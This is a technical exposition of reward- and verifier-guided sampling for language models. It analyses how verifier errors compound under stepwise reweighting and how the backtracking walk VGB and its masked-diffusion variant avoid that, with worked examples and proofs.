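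The logarithmic factors can be large. In the hundred-letter problem with the a-biased verifier, this routine draws about 31,500 letters to keep the rejection-sampling error below 0.01. A sampler given the right threshold for an exact verifier would need about 150. The routine also requires bounds on C_act and ε_V, which are seldom available. In experiments with large vocabularies, Rohatgi and colleagues instead draw 32 candidates from the base model and pick one with probability proportional to its score, which only approximates the reweighted distribution.

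### One algorithm under several names

Several published methods use this algorithm and differ mainly in where the scores come from. *FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) trains a classifier to predict from an unfinished text whether the finished text will have a desired attribute. When the reward is 0 or 1, the probability the classifier estimates is the true value. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal et al., 2023) reweights tokens with a learned "prefix scorer". It also proposes a blockwise variant that applies best-of-N to blocks instead of reweighting, drawing K blocks and keeping the one with the highest score. Zhu and Lu call stepwise reweighting "single-particle guided SMC" because it is particle filtering with a single draft.

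Reward-guided token search scores candidate tokens with a reward model of the kind that developers train for alignment. In ARGS, a method by Khanov and colleagues, the sampler adds a multiple of the reward model's score to each candidate token's log-probability, which is equivalent to reweighting by V̂(s) = exp(r(s)/β). It then takes the top token or samples one. However, the reward model is trained on comparisons of complete answers. Rashid and colleagues prove that such training leaves the scores of partial answers arbitrary, because the loss depends only on the scores of complete ones. For example, a reward model that gives 0 to every unfinished answer and the correct reward to every finished one fits the data perfectly, but a sampler that uses it would follow the base model until the last token.

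Their remedy is to train on partial answers as well. If people preferred one answer to another, its first h tokens count as preferred to the first h tokens of the other. On a summarisation task, the greedy version of this method earned an average reward of 2.06, against 1.57 for ARGS, each with a standard error of about 0.2. The scores are no longer arbitrary, but they still aren't the true values. With unlimited data, they reflect how often completions of one partial answer beat completions of another in the preference data, whereas the true value averages exp(r/β) over the base model's own completions.

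Locally constrained decoding needs no training. Its verifier returns 1 until the text breaks a constraint, and 0 after that, so the sampler draws each token from the base model's distribution restricted to permitted tokens. Rohatgi and colleagues describe this method as the dominant one for generating text under constraints such as a programming language's grammar. Its verifier is weaker than the yes/no verifier of Botta and colleagues, which also rejects partial answers that no continuation can make valid.

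### From single steps to whole answers

A short calculation shows how the errors at single steps combine. Let m(s) be the average of the verifier's scores one step after s, weighted by the base model's probabilities. The sampler picks z after s with probability π_ref(z | s) · V̂(sz)/m(s). Let s_h be the first h steps of an answer y, and suppose that the verifier returns the exact reward τ(y) for the finished answer. Multiplying the probabilities of all H steps and regrouping the factors gives the probability that the sampler produces y:

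π_step(y) = [π_ref(y) · τ(y) / m(∅)] · [V̂(s_1)/m(s_1)] · [V̂(s_2)/m(s_2)] · … · [V̂(s_(H−1))/m(s_(H−1))],

where ∅ is the empty answer. The first bracket is proportional to the target. Each later bracket is the one-step mismatch at one partial answer, and the mismatches multiply. If the product were the same for every answer, it would cancel in the normalization and do no harm. The output is wrong to the extent that the product varies between answers.

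For locally constrained decoding, V̂(s) is 1 along any valid answer, and m(s) is the probability that the base model's next token obeys the constraint. Each position therefore divides an answer's probability by m(s). An answer that passes through a position where m(s) is a thousandth is oversampled a thousandfold relative to an answer that never meets such a position. In the three-bit example from Botta and colleagues, the constraint rules out half of the base model's next-token probability a second time only after 11, so 110 appears twice as often as the other valid strings.

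For example, Rohatgi and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-0.5B for a one-sentence story without the letter e, and only 6 of 10,000 unguided answers complied. Locally constrained decoding produced a sentence about a party with "two hamburgars". The base model would rarely write that spelling, but the usual one contains an e. A sample from the target distribution would more likely have avoided the word, because the true value of the text so far is already low once the word's first few letters are written. The sampler can also stall when almost every likely next token contains an e, and one 16-token answer took 148,251 steps.

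### Ten per cent too much for one letter

The first of two examples by Rohatgi and colleagues uses the a-biased verifier, whose scores are too high by a factor of 1+ε_V after an a. At each position, the weights for a, b and c are in the ratio 1+ε_V to 1 to 0. The sampler therefore picks a with probability (1+ε_V)/(2+ε_V), which is 0.524 for ε_V = 0.1, instead of the target's 0.5. Exact rewards for finished answers correct this only at the last letter.

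In an answer of 1,000 letters, the sampler writes about 524 a's on average instead of 500. Under the target, the number of a's has a standard deviation of about 16, so the excess is about 1.5 standard deviations. The two distributions differ only in how the number of a's is distributed, so a normal approximation to that number gives the approximate total variation distance.

| Length of answer | Average number of a's | Standard deviation under the target | Distance from the target |
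|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52.4 | 5 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 524 | 16 | 0.55 |
| 10,000 | 5,238 | 50 | 0.98 |

The excess grows in proportion to H, but the random variation in the count grows only with √H. The distance is therefore about ε_V · √H/5 when this value is small, and approaches 1 as answers get longer. Keeping the distance at 0.1 for 1,000 letters would require a verifier bias of about 1.6 per cent.

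None of these answers contains a c, so they all still earn the full reward, and someone who needs only one valid answer loses nothing. But the output can be much less varied than the target. At least half of the target's answers have no more a's than b's. At 1,000 letters, an answer with equal numbers of a's and b's is about 3 times rarer in the sampler's output than under the target. At 10,000 letters, it is about 85,000 times rarer, and answers with fewer a's are even more underrepresented. Drawing more samples is not a practical way to make up for that.

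### Scores that arrive one step late

The second example is the coin-flip problem with the delayed verifier, V̂(sz) = V*(s), where the loss appears in the reward itself. In KL-regularised terms, the reward r is the fraction of ones and β = 1/H. Under the target, each bit is 1 with probability e/(1+e), or about 0.73.

The verifier gives the same score whether the next bit is 0 or 1, so reweighting by that score has no effect and the sampler reproduces the base model exactly. For H = 100, its output contains about 50 ones on average, compared with 73 under the target. In the product above, each mismatch cancels the gain or loss in true value from the latest flip, which removes the reward's effect entirely. Using exact rewards for finished answers would again correct only the last bit.

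The regret is how far the sampler falls below the target in the KL-regularised objective J. The target's J is log((1+e)/2), about 0.62. The sampler's J is 0.5, because its average reward is one half and it stays at the base model, so it has no penalty. The regret is therefore about 0.12 at every horizon. This is smaller than the difference in average reward, 0.23, because J subtracts a penalty of 0.11 for the target's move away from the base model.

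A trained verifier could plausibly lag in this way, since a mistake in a proof may be hard to recognise until the next line depends on it. In the example, the score of each partial answer depends on every bit except the latest, so a low score reveals a bad bit only after the sampler has committed to it. Backtracking uses this delayed information.

### How large the error can get

Rohatgi and colleagues prove a general upper bound for verifiers with uniform error 1+ε_V. If the sampler draws each step exactly from the reweighted distribution, the finished answer is within total variation distance

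H · √(2 log(1+ε_V))

of the target. Rejection sampling adds a small error of its own, which more proposals can reduce. The proof bounds the distance between the sampler's next-step distribution and the target's, then adds these distances over all H steps.

For ε_V = 0.1, the bound exceeds 1 from the third step on, so it guarantees nothing. Using it to guarantee a distance of 0.1 over 1,000 steps would require an ε_V of about 5 × 10^-9. But the letter example suggests that a bias of about one per cent should be enough, and examining a single step more closely confirms this.

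Fix a partial answer s and let f(z) = log(V̂(sz)/V*(sz)). The sampler's next-step probabilities are the target's multiplied by exp(f(z)) and rescaled to sum to 1. The KL divergence of the first distribution from the second equals the integral of t · Var_t(f) for t from 0 to 1, where Var_t is the variance of f after multiplying the target's probabilities by exp(t · f) and rescaling. Since f lies between −log(1+ε_V) and log(1+ε_V), its variance is at most the square of log(1+ε_V), and the integral is at most half of that. KL divergences add up over steps. Pinsker's inequality, which bounds the total variation distance by the square root of half the KL divergence, then gives

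distance ≤ ½ · √H · log(1+ε_V).

An ε_V of 0.006 is now enough for a distance of 0.1 over 1,000 steps. The distance in the letter example also grows in proportion to ε_V · √H, so the bound has the correct dependence on ε_V and H. Stepwise reweighting therefore cannot be guaranteed to stay accurate over long answers if ε_V stays fixed.

Rohatgi and colleagues bound the regret by 2βH · log(1+ε_V), but the variance argument gives a smaller bound of βH · (log(1+ε_V))²/2. For ε_V = 0.01, this is about 400 times smaller, though it still grows in proportion to H. Rohatgi and colleagues describe growth in proportion to both the horizon and the error in the regularised value as inherent to the algorithm. They support this with a KL-regularised version of the letter example, but their calculation counts what the letter a adds to the divergence and omits what the other letters subtract.

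Zhu and Lu bound the distance in terms of the one-step error ε instead. After t steps, the sampler's distribution is within 2tε of the distribution proportional to π_ref · V̂ at that length. For finished answers, that distribution is the target. For a full answer of H steps, the bound is below 1 only if ε is below 1/(2H), which is 0.005 for 100 steps. They conclude that the method brings the output closer to the target only when ε is below this threshold.

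An upper bound can't establish that. With 100 letters, the a-biased verifier has a one-step error of 0.1, twenty times the threshold, yet the output is within 0.19 of the target. The base model alone is at a distance of almost 1, because its output almost always includes c. (Zhu and Lu's setting excludes scores of zero, but giving answers with a c a tiny positive reward would hardly change these figures.) The errors do less harm here than the bound allows because they depend on each letter separately and largely average out.

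The threshold does describe what can happen when errors push in the same direction. Suppose that V̂/m is 1+ε at every partial answer that begins with 0 and 1/(1+ε) at every one that begins with 1. The product then multiplies the odds that an answer begins with 0 by (1+ε)^(2(H−1)). This factor is about e at ε = 1/(2H). At ε = 0.05 and H = 100, it is about 16,000, so nearly every answer would begin with 0 even if the target began with 0 only half the time. A developer who knows only that ε is below 1/(2H) has a guarantee, though a weak one near the threshold. Above the threshold, the outcome depends on how the errors are arranged.

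### Verifiers whose errors do not compound

For some imperfect verifiers, errors do not build up with the number of steps. Suppose V̂(s) = m(s) for every partial answer, so that each score is exactly the average of the scores one step later. Then every mismatch in the product is 1. Such a verifier is the exact value function of a different reward, its own score for finished answers, and stepwise reweighting samples exactly from the base model reweighted by that score.

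The only remaining error is the difference between the verifier's final score and the true reward. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that, for any horizon, the distance from the target is then at most √(2 log(1+ε_V)) plus the error from rejection sampling. The first term is 0.44 when ε_V = 0.1. The variance argument, applied once to whole answers, lowers it to about 0.05. Replacing the verifier's final score with the exact reward would break the consistency at the last step, unless the verifier was already exact.

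A verifier trained by regression need not be consistent, because the fit does not tie the score of a partial answer to the scores that follow it. The same applies to the reward model that Rashid and colleagues train on partial answers. They prove that their next-token probabilities are proportional to a ratio of two different aligned models, one for texts of length h and one for texts of length h−1. These would belong to a single model only if the shorter-text model gave each partial answer the total probability of its one-token extensions under the longer-text model. This condition is equivalent to consistency of the scores, up to a constant for each length. Rashid and colleagues accept the discrepancy to keep the method fast, because computing the next-token probabilities of a single aligned model exactly would require sums over exponentially many completions.

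Consistency can instead be built into the way a developer represents the scores. Take a second language model π̃, for example a fine-tuned copy of the base model, and define

V̂(sz) = V̂(s) · π̃(z | s)/π_ref(z | s).

The average of V̂(sz) under the base model is V̂(s) times the sum of π̃(z | s) over all z. That sum is 1, so the average equals V̂(s) and the verifier is consistent, however poorly π̃ was trained. Rohatgi and colleagues call such a verifier an implicit value function. They suggest that their result explains why these verifiers seem to guide single tokens better than explicitly trained ones in other researchers' experiments, but add that implicit values may be harder to learn.

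Reweighting the base model with such a verifier, however, only recovers π̃, a second language model that the developer has already trained and could sample from directly. The verifier also usually stops being consistent when the base model changes. If the ratio comes from a small model and its fine-tuned copy, and the sampler uses it to steer a larger model, the average of V̂(sz) under the larger model's probabilities generally differs from V̂(s), and mismatches can build up again.

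The guarantee also assumes that ε_V stays small at every length, which is a strong requirement for an implicit verifier. Let π̃ be a model that writes a with probability 0.524 and b otherwise, as the biased sampler did. The implicit verifier built from π̃ is perfectly consistent, but its scores are the true values multiplied by π̃(s)/π*(s), which is about 1/130 for a string of one hundred b's. The explicit verifier was never wrong by more than a factor of 1.1, and its error accumulated during sampling, whereas the implicit verifier's scores already contain the same accumulated error.

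## Backtracking: a random walk that can delete steps

Stepwise reweighting accumulates errors because it keeps every step it takes. To address this, Rohatgi and colleagues propose value-guided sampling with stochastic backtracking (VGB), which uses the same base model and verifier but can also delete the latest step. If the final reward is exact, VGB's output distribution can come as close to the target as the user wants, even when every score of a partial answer is wrong by a constant factor. VGB is slower, though, because it needs on the order of H² moves to reach a finished answer, while stepwise reweighting needs H.

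### Adding, deleting and waiting

The partial answers form a tree. The empty answer is the root, each partial answer s has its one-step extensions sz as branches, and the complete answers are the leaves. VGB walks on this tree, starting at the root. At each move it stays where it is with probability 1/2. Otherwise it goes to a neighbour of the current partial answer s, with probability proportional to these weights:

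- π_ref(z | s) · V̂(sz) for adding the step z;
- V̂(s) for deleting the last step of s.

VGB cannot delete a step at the root or add one at a leaf. After a fixed number of moves T, it returns the answer if it is at a leaf and otherwise restarts from the root.

The walk weights each possible next step as stepwise reweighting does. These weights sum to m(s), the average of the verifier's scores one step after s. When the walk moves, it therefore deletes a step with probability V̂(s)/(V̂(s) + m(s)). Deletion is more likely than addition if a partial answer scores higher than its continuations do on average.

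The delayed verifier in the coin-flip problem cannot guide stepwise reweighting, but it does lead VGB to delete zeros more often than ones. The current score is the true value from before the latest flip, and the average score one step later is the true value after it. If that flip was a 1, the average is 1.46 times the current score, and VGB deletes in 41 per cent of its moves. If it was a 0, the ratio is 0.54, and VGB deletes in 65 per cent.

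Without the pauses, the length of the partial answer would alternate between even and odd with each move, so the distribution of the walk's position would never converge.

### Why intermediate errors do not bias the answer

At a partial answer s, multiply all the weights by π_ref(s). This leaves the walk unchanged, because only the proportions matter. The weight for adding z becomes π_ref(sz) · V̂(sz), and the weight for deleting the last step becomes π_ref(s) · V̂(s). In both cases, the weight depends only on the longer of the two partial answers that the move connects. Each connection in the tree therefore has one weight,

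f(s) = π_ref(s) · V̂(s),

where s is its longer end, and this weight applies in both directions.

Let w(s) be the total weight of the connections at s, and let W be the sum of w over the whole tree. Suppose that the walk is at s with probability w(s)/W. The probability that it is there and then moves along a connection of weight f is

w(s)/W · 1/2 · f/w(s) = f/(2W).

The expression is the same from either end of the connection, so equal probability flows in each direction. These probabilities therefore stay the same from one move to the next, which makes them the walk's stationary distribution. A walk with this balance is called reversible. Whichever reachable position the walk starts from, its distribution converges to the stationary one.

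A leaf y has a single connection, with weight π_ref(y) · τ(y), so its stationary probability is proportional to π*(y). The scores of partial answers change W, and therefore the share of time the walk spends at leaves, but they don't change the relative probabilities of the leaves. Under stepwise reweighting, by contrast, every intermediate score contributes a factor V̂/m to the probability of the finished answer.

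The argument requires the verifier to give a nonzero score to every partial answer from which the walk needs to continue, since the walk could otherwise never reach the leaves beyond it. It also requires the scores to stay fixed. If the verifier returned a new random estimate at each query, a connection's weight would change during the walk, so the sampler has to store each estimate when it first computes it.

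### Two tokens

Suppose the base model writes two fair bits, and 00, 01 and 10 are valid answers but 11 is not. The target gives each valid answer probability 1/3. The true value of the prefix 0 is 1, because both continuations are valid, and the true value of the prefix 1 is 1/2. The verifier gives both prefixes a score of 1, which is too high for the prefix 1, but the rewards of finished answers are exact.

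Stepwise reweighting picks 0 or 1 as the first bit with equal probability. After a 1 it can only add a 0, so it outputs 10 half the time, and 00 and 01 a quarter of the time each.

For VGB, the connections from the root to the prefixes have weight 1/2 each. The connections to the three valid answers have weight 1/4 each, and the one to 11 has weight 0. Adding the weights at each position gives the stationary distribution.

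| Position | Total weight of its connections | Share of time |
|---|---|---|
| Empty answer | 1 | 4/14 |
| Prefix 0 | 1 | 4/14 |
| Prefix 1 | 3/4 | 3/14 |
| 00, 01 and 10 | 1/4 each | 1/14 each |
| 11 | 0 | 0 |

The walk spends 3/14 of its time at leaves, divided equally among the valid answers. It still visits the prefix 1 more often than it would with an exact verifier. But when it moves from there, it deletes a step two-thirds of the time, compared with half the time from the prefix 0. The extra deletions from the prefix 1 cancel the excess visits.

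The correction is complete only if the user fixes the number of moves in advance. Rohatgi and colleagues' experiments instead stop as soon as the walk reaches a leaf, which saves time but, as they acknowledge, can bias the output. In the two-token problem, each time the walk leaves the root, it is equally likely to move to the prefix 0 or the prefix 1. It then reaches a leaf before returning to the root with probability 1/2 from the prefix 0 and 1/3 from the prefix 1. The first leaf it reaches therefore starts with 0 with probability 3/5.

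| Procedure | 00 | 01 | 10 | Distance from the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise reweighting | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| VGB, stopped at the first leaf | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.07 |
| VGB, at a leaf after many moves | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |

With an exact verifier, stopping at the first leaf does not bias the output. At every partial answer between the root and the leaves, the walk is equally likely to add or delete a step, so the partial answer's length at any moment is independent of its content.

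The same coin flips explain why the number of moves is quadratic in H. The length goes up and down at random between 0 and H, and such a walk takes H² moves on average to get from one end to the other, not counting pauses. In the hundred-letter problem with an exact verifier, VGB makes 10,000 moves on average before it first reaches a leaf, even though no deletions were needed.

### How many moves are enough

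Rohatgi and colleagues prove a bound for any verifier with uniform error 1+ε_V and exact final rewards. After

T = Õ(H² · (1+ε_V)⁴ · log(1/δ))

moves, where Õ hides logarithmic factors, the walk is at a leaf with probability at least 1/(8(1+ε_V)H). Given that it is at a leaf, its answer is within total variation distance δ of the target. With KL-regularised rewards, a similar number of moves brings the regret below βδ. The error therefore vanishes as T grows, for any fixed ε_V, whereas no amount of computation removes the bias of stepwise reweighting. A worse verifier costs only time: doubling 1+ε_V multiplies the number of moves per run by 16.

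The share of time at leaves follows from the weights. Every connection counts at both of its ends, so W is twice the total weight of all connections. The connections to the leaves add up to Z, the average reward of the base model. The connections to partial answers of length h add up to the verifier's mean score over the base model's drafts of that length, which is Z multiplied by the overestimation average from the average-case condition. Hence

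share of time at leaves = 1 / (2 · the sum of the overestimation averages over all H lengths).

This is 1/(2H) with an exact verifier, or one in 200 for a hundred letters, and about one in 210 with the a-biased verifier.

The time the walk takes to approach its stationary distribution depends on bottlenecks. The conductance, Φ, is the smallest probability that the walk leaves a set of positions on its next move, taken over all sets that hold at most half of the stationary probability. If the conductance is low, the walk can get stuck in some region or fail to find its way into one.

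In a tree, it is enough to examine a partial answer s together with everything that extends it, because the only way out of this branch is to delete the last step of s. With an exact verifier, each length below s contributes the same total weight, equal to the weight of the connection above s. The branch has at most H lengths, every connection counts at most twice, and the walk pauses half the time, so the probability of leaving is at least 1/(4H). A verifier with uniform error can make the exit too light by a factor of 1+ε_V and the rest of the branch too heavy by the same factor. This gives

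Φ ≥ 1/(4(1+ε_V)²H).

By a standard theorem, the χ² divergence from the stationary distribution shrinks at least as fast as exp(−Φ²T/2) over T moves. Its initial value is at most the inverse of the root's stationary probability, and this inverse is at most 2(1+ε_V)²H. Since Φ is of order 1/H, the divergence becomes small after about H² moves, up to a logarithmic factor.

The constants in this proof are large. For 100 steps, ε_V = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, it requires about 14 million moves per run, and only about one run in 210 then ends at a leaf. With an exact verifier, the walk takes 10,000 moves to reach its first leaf, which suggests that the bound is pessimistic but does not by itself justify a short run.

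If the steps are tokens from a small vocabulary, the sampler can compute all the weights at each move. If they are blocks, it uses rejection sampling, where half of the proposals delete the last block and half add a block from the base model. Each move then takes about C_act · (1+ε_V)² proposals, up to logarithmic factors, and the sampler again needs rough estimates of C_act and ε_V in advance.

### Rough counts and exact samples

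The walk and its conductance argument come from a 1989 paper by Alistair Sinclair and Mark Jerrum on how to draw a uniformly random solution to a set of constraints, using only rough estimates of how many solutions each partial assignment can lead to. Their walk is VGB with a uniform base model and a reward of 0 or 1, because the true value of a partial answer is then the fraction of its completions that are solutions. Rohatgi and colleagues extend the walk to other base models and rewards.

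Liu and Yin (2026), in *Approximating #BIS in exp(Õ(n^{1/3})) Time*, compare the walk with the older method, which descends from the root and picks each branch according to the estimated counts. Errors in the older method multiply along the path, so for a problem with d variables it needs estimates accurate to a relative error of order 1/d. In the walk, errors do not compound this way but increase the running time. If all estimates are within a factor r of the truth, the leaves have stationary probability at least 1/(2rd), and the conductance is at least 1/(4r²d).

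Counting the independent sets of a bipartite graph, which are the sets of vertices with no edge between any two of them, shows how much error the walk can tolerate. Estimates that are fast enough to compute are off by a factor of e^b, where b grows with the size of the graph, and the walk corrects for this by running longer by a factor of e^O(b). More accurate estimates would shorten the walk but take longer to compute. The best balance gives a total time of exp(O(n^(1/3) · log^(4/3) n)) for n vertices at fixed accuracy, which is much slower than polynomial time but much faster than exponential time in n.

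### Scores must be comparable across lengths

Unlike stepwise reweighting, VGB compares scores across lengths, so a factor common to all the scores at one length can push the walk towards the root.

A checker for the hundred-letter problem might score every partial answer without a c as 1. Stepwise reweighting with this checker is locally constrained decoding, which on this problem samples exactly from the target in 100 steps. VGB with the same checker gives weight 1 to deleting a letter and a total weight of 2/3 to adding one, so 60 per cent of its moves are deletions. It therefore tends to move back towards the empty answer, and would take about 5 × 10^18 moves on average to reach a leaf.

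Multiplying the scores at length h by (2/3)^(100−h) makes them exact and removes the drift. Rohatgi and colleagues use the same kind of correction when generating text without the letter e, where nobody knows the true values. They multiply the checker's score by α^(H−h) and try several values of α between 0 and 1. A smaller α raises the scores of longer texts relative to shorter ones, so the walk deletes less often.

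The uniform error bound rules out severe drift. The checker's uniform error is about (3/2)^99, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee for it. A developer who wants to use VGB with a verifier trained only to rank drafts of equal length would first have to put its scores on a common scale across lengths.

### When the final reward is unknown

When a task has no exact test of a finished answer, VGB must also use the verifier's score at the leaves. The walk is still reversible, but it now converges to the base model reweighted by V̂(y) instead of τ(y). If the final scores are within a factor κ of the true rewards, the limiting probability of any answer is within a factor κ² of its target probability. Running the walk longer cannot remove this difference, because the sampler has no information to distinguish the two distributions.

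However, the error no longer depends on the horizon. Suppose the a-biased verifier also scores finished answers 1.1 times too high when they end in an a. Answers from VGB's limiting distribution then end in a with probability 0.524 instead of 0.5, but the distribution is otherwise correct. Its distance from the target is 0.024 at every answer length, whereas under stepwise reweighting the distance approaches 1 as answers get longer.

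Stepwise reweighting also avoids this growth if the verifier is consistent. Backtracking gives a comparable guarantee without requiring consistency, but it uses more computation per answer.

### Errors that are small only on average

The conductance argument needs a bound on the verifier's error at every partial answer, because a single bad score can create a bottleneck. Suppose a verifier for the hundred-letter problem is exact except on the string of twenty a's, which it scores a million times too low. The target starts with twenty a's about once in a million answers, so the average of V*/V̂ at this length is about 1.95, and the average-case condition holds with ε_V just under 1. But the walk would enter this branch only about once in 4 × 10^14 moves, so it cannot converge over the whole tree in any reasonable time, even though the branch holds only about a millionth of the target probability.

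For this situation, Rohatgi and colleagues prove a guarantee that lets the walk neglect a small part of the target. It assumes only the average-case condition at every length, including full length, and needs no exact final reward. VGB makes

T = Õ(H⁵ · (1+ε_V)⁶ / δ⁴)

moves and returns its position at a uniformly random time among them. Let π̂(y) be the probability that it returns the complete answer y. Then, for an answer y drawn from the target,

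π*(y)/π̂(y) ≤ 48H(1+ε_V)²/δ with probability at least 1−δ.

There is therefore a limit on how much rarer most answers that the target produces can be in VGB's output. For H = 100, ε_V = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, that limit is a factor of about 53,000. This guarantees coverage, but π̂ can still be far from π* in total variation distance. Part of the factor H is unavoidable, because the walk spends most of its time away from the leaves.

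The important property of VGB's bound is that it grows linearly in H. With the a-biased verifier and 100,000 letters, stepwise reweighting makes an answer with as many a's as b's about 2 × 10^49 times rarer than it is under the target, while VGB's bound is about 53 million.

The theorem applies only when each step is chosen from a small set. If each step were a block of tokens, the sampler would need rejection sampling at every move, and an average-case condition doesn't limit how many proposals a badly scored partial answer might need.

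### Settling locally

The proof for VGB uses local stationarity, a recent tool for random walks that converge too slowly to analyse as a whole. Such a walk may settle within one well-connected region long before it has reached the others.

Let μ(s) be the stationary probability of s, and let g(s) be the probability that VGB returns s, divided by μ(s). If the walk had converged, g would be 1 everywhere. At the root, where the walk starts, g is at least 1, because a reversible walk that stays put with probability 1/2 at each step is always at least as likely to be at its starting point as it is in the long run.

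Elsewhere, g can differ between the two ends of a connection, but as long as it does, each move reduces the χ² divergence of the walk's distribution from the stationary one. This divergence starts below 1/μ(root), which limits how much it can fall in total, so the squared differences must be small on average over T moves. More precisely, the sum over all connections of f/(2W) times the average squared difference is at most 1/(T · μ(root)).

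Now follow an answer y from the target down from the root, and let s_h be its first h steps. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average change in g at step h satisfies

E_π*|g(s_h) − g(s_(h−1))| ≤ √( E_π*[V*/V̂] · E_π*[(V̂/V*) · (g(s_h) − g(s_(h−1)))²] ).

The underestimation average bounds the first factor by 1+ε_V. The second factor is the sum of the squared differences at length h, weighted by f/Z. The overestimation average keeps W below 2H(1+ε_V)Z, and the two averages together keep 1/μ(root) below 2H(1+ε_V)². Adding up all H steps, the average difference between g at the leaf and g at the root is at most

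η = √(8H³(1+ε_V)⁴/T).

So when T is well above H³, g at the leaf is close to its value at the root for most of the target's answers. The neglected branch of twenty a's can have g near 0 because it contributes so little to the average.

This calculation gives a coverage bound of the same form as the theorem's, but with on the order of H³/δ² moves instead of H⁵/δ⁴. Rohatgi and colleagues note that they did not try to optimize the power of H. If the final reward is exact, the stationary distribution at the leaves is the target itself, and the calculation also shows that the distribution of answers VGB returns at a leaf is within distance η/(1−η) of it. For H = 100 and ε_V = 0.05, reaching a distance of 0.1 would take about 1.2 billion moves per run. That is far too many for practical use, but the number is polynomial in H, and the guarantee requires accuracy only on average.

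### From coverage to reward

Coverage is enough for a user who wants one good answer and can test finished answers. Run VGB N times and keep the result with the highest reward, as in best-of-N. For a reward r of 0 or 1, Rohatgi and colleagues prove a bound for any sampler π that covers the target in the following sense: an answer drawn from the target has π*(y)/π(y) ≥ F(ε) with probability at most ε. With

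N = F(ε) · log(1/δ)

draws, the expected reward of the chosen answer is at least the target's expected reward minus ε and δ. Their statement prints 1/F(ε) in place of F(ε), but the proof requires the factor F(ε).

To prove the bound, let p be the target's success rate minus ε. An answer from the target is both correct and well covered with probability at least p. Each draw from the sampler produces such an answer with probability at least p/F(ε). The probability that none of the N draws does is therefore at most exp(−Np/F(ε)) = δ^p, so at least one does with probability at least 1 − δ^p ≥ p − δ.

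For VGB, F(ε) is the coverage bound 48H(1+ε_V)²/ε. With H = 100, ε_V = 0.05 and both ε and δ equal to 0.1, N is about 122,000 runs. The reward in this result can be any 0-or-1 test of a finished answer, including one not used to define the target. If the same reward defines the target, the user can put it at the leaves from the start. VGB then never visits a wrong leaf, so the user doesn't need to choose among answers. The bound assumes that the test is exact, because choosing the best of many answers by a faulty score creates additional problems.

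### Spending more time at the leaves

Under the uniform error bound, VGB needs about H² moves per run and about H runs before one ends at a leaf, or about H³ moves in all. In 2010, Thomas Hayes and Alistair Sinclair proposed two changes to the original walk that also apply to VGB.

Making the walk wait longer at leaves reduces the total number of moves. If the walk leaves every leaf k times less often, the stationary weight of every leaf grows by a factor of k, and the proportions between leaves stay the same. In the two-token problem, the standard walk leaves a leaf with probability 1/2 per move. Lowering this to 1/8 raises the share of time at leaves from 3/14 to 12/23. For longer answers, a k of order H makes this share a constant. The longer waits can raise a branch's weight above the bound in the conductance argument by at most a constant factor. A run therefore still takes about H²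 moves, and the total number of moves falls from H³ to H². Rohatgi and colleagues suspect that H² may be a fundamental barrier for algorithms of this type.

The other change gives the walk momentum, so that it tends to keep its direction. Each partial answer has two copies, one for when the walk is adding steps and one for when it is deleting them. The connection above s has weight π_ref(s) · V̂(s), and those below it have total weight π_ref(s) · m(s). In the ordinary walk, flows run both ways along these connections and mostly cancel. The walk with momentum turns only to account for the part that doesn't cancel. While adding steps, it switches to deleting at s with probability 1 − m(s)/V̂(s) if V̂(s) is larger than m(s), and never otherwise. While deleting steps, it switches to adding with probability 1 − V̂(s)/m(s) if m(s) is larger, and never otherwise.

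With an exact verifier, a walk with momentum goes straight to a leaf in H moves. With the a-biased verifier, V̂(s)/m(s) is 1.1/1.05 after an a, so the walk turns back after about one a in 22 on the way down. It deletes steps where the verifier's scores are inconsistent, instead of half the time everywhere. Rohatgi and colleagues implement the walk with momentum only for small vocabularies.

### Deleting a token anywhere

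VGB can undo an early mistake only by deleting everything after it. A walk that starts from a 100-token answer and adds or deletes tokens with equal probability has only about a 1 in 90 chance of getting back to the tenth token before it completes an answer again.

*VGB for Masked Diffusion Model* (Jeon, Vuong and Tao, 2026) removes this restriction for masked diffusion language models. These models start from a sequence of mask symbols and reveal tokens in any order, so a partial answer can have gaps. The paper's sampler, MDM-VGB, can reveal any masked token or mask any revealed one. The true value of a partially masked sequence is the expected reward of the complete sequences that agree with its revealed tokens.

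The obvious extension gives each connection the same weight as before, π_ref · V̂ at the end with more revealed tokens. Jeon and colleagues prove that this walk converges exponentially slowly, even with an exact verifier. In a sequence of n tokens with k revealed, each position, masked or revealed, has a total weight equal to the current value. The walk therefore reveals a token with probability (n−k)/n and masks one with probability k/n. This makes it tend towards half-masked sequences, which exponentially outnumber complete ones. For n = 81, it would take about 2^81 moves, or 2 × 10^24, to reveal the whole sequence.

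When MDM-VGB changes one token at a time, it corrects this by dividing the weight of each connection between k and k+1 revealed tokens by the binomial coefficient C(n−1, k). With an exact verifier, the total weights for revealing and for masking are then equal at every k between 0 and n, so the number of revealed tokens behaves like the length in VGB. The walk takes 81² = 6,561 moves on average to first complete an 81-token sequence.

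A further parameter, λ, controls how the walk chooses which token to mask. MDM-VGB multiplies the weight of each connection between two incomplete sequences by V̂(p)^λ, where p is the sequence with fewer revealed tokens. At λ = 0, the walk picks the token to mask uniformly at random. At λ = 1, the walk is 50 times as likely to mask a token if doing so gives a score of 0.5 rather than 0.01. The walk therefore tends to remove tokens that spoil an otherwise promising sequence. The factor does not apply to connections with complete sequences, so the stationary probabilities of complete sequences are still proportional to π_ref · τ. Jeon and colleagues found that a moderate λ works best, because the walk then removes bad tokens but still explores alternatives.

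The version that changes one token at a time provably converges to the target in a number of moves quadratic in n. The proof assumes exact final rewards and a verifier with bounded uniform error and scores between two fixed limits. It also assumes that the base model's predictions are the conditional probabilities of a single distribution, whatever order the tokens appear in. A left-to-right model defines such a distribution automatically, but a trained masked model may give slightly different probabilities to the same sequence in different orders. The weights in the two directions then no longer match exactly.

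In experiments, the version with momentum achieved higher rewards than best-of-N with the same amount of compute, and higher rewards than a verifier-guided sampler that never re-masks the tokens it reveals. The tasks included Sudoku and generating small molecules, and the advantage was largest where the unguided model rarely succeeded. MDM-VGB can also start from a complete but faulty sequence and repair it. On strings of brackets that must balance, it reached near-perfect accuracy with substantially fewer moves than left-to-right VGB.

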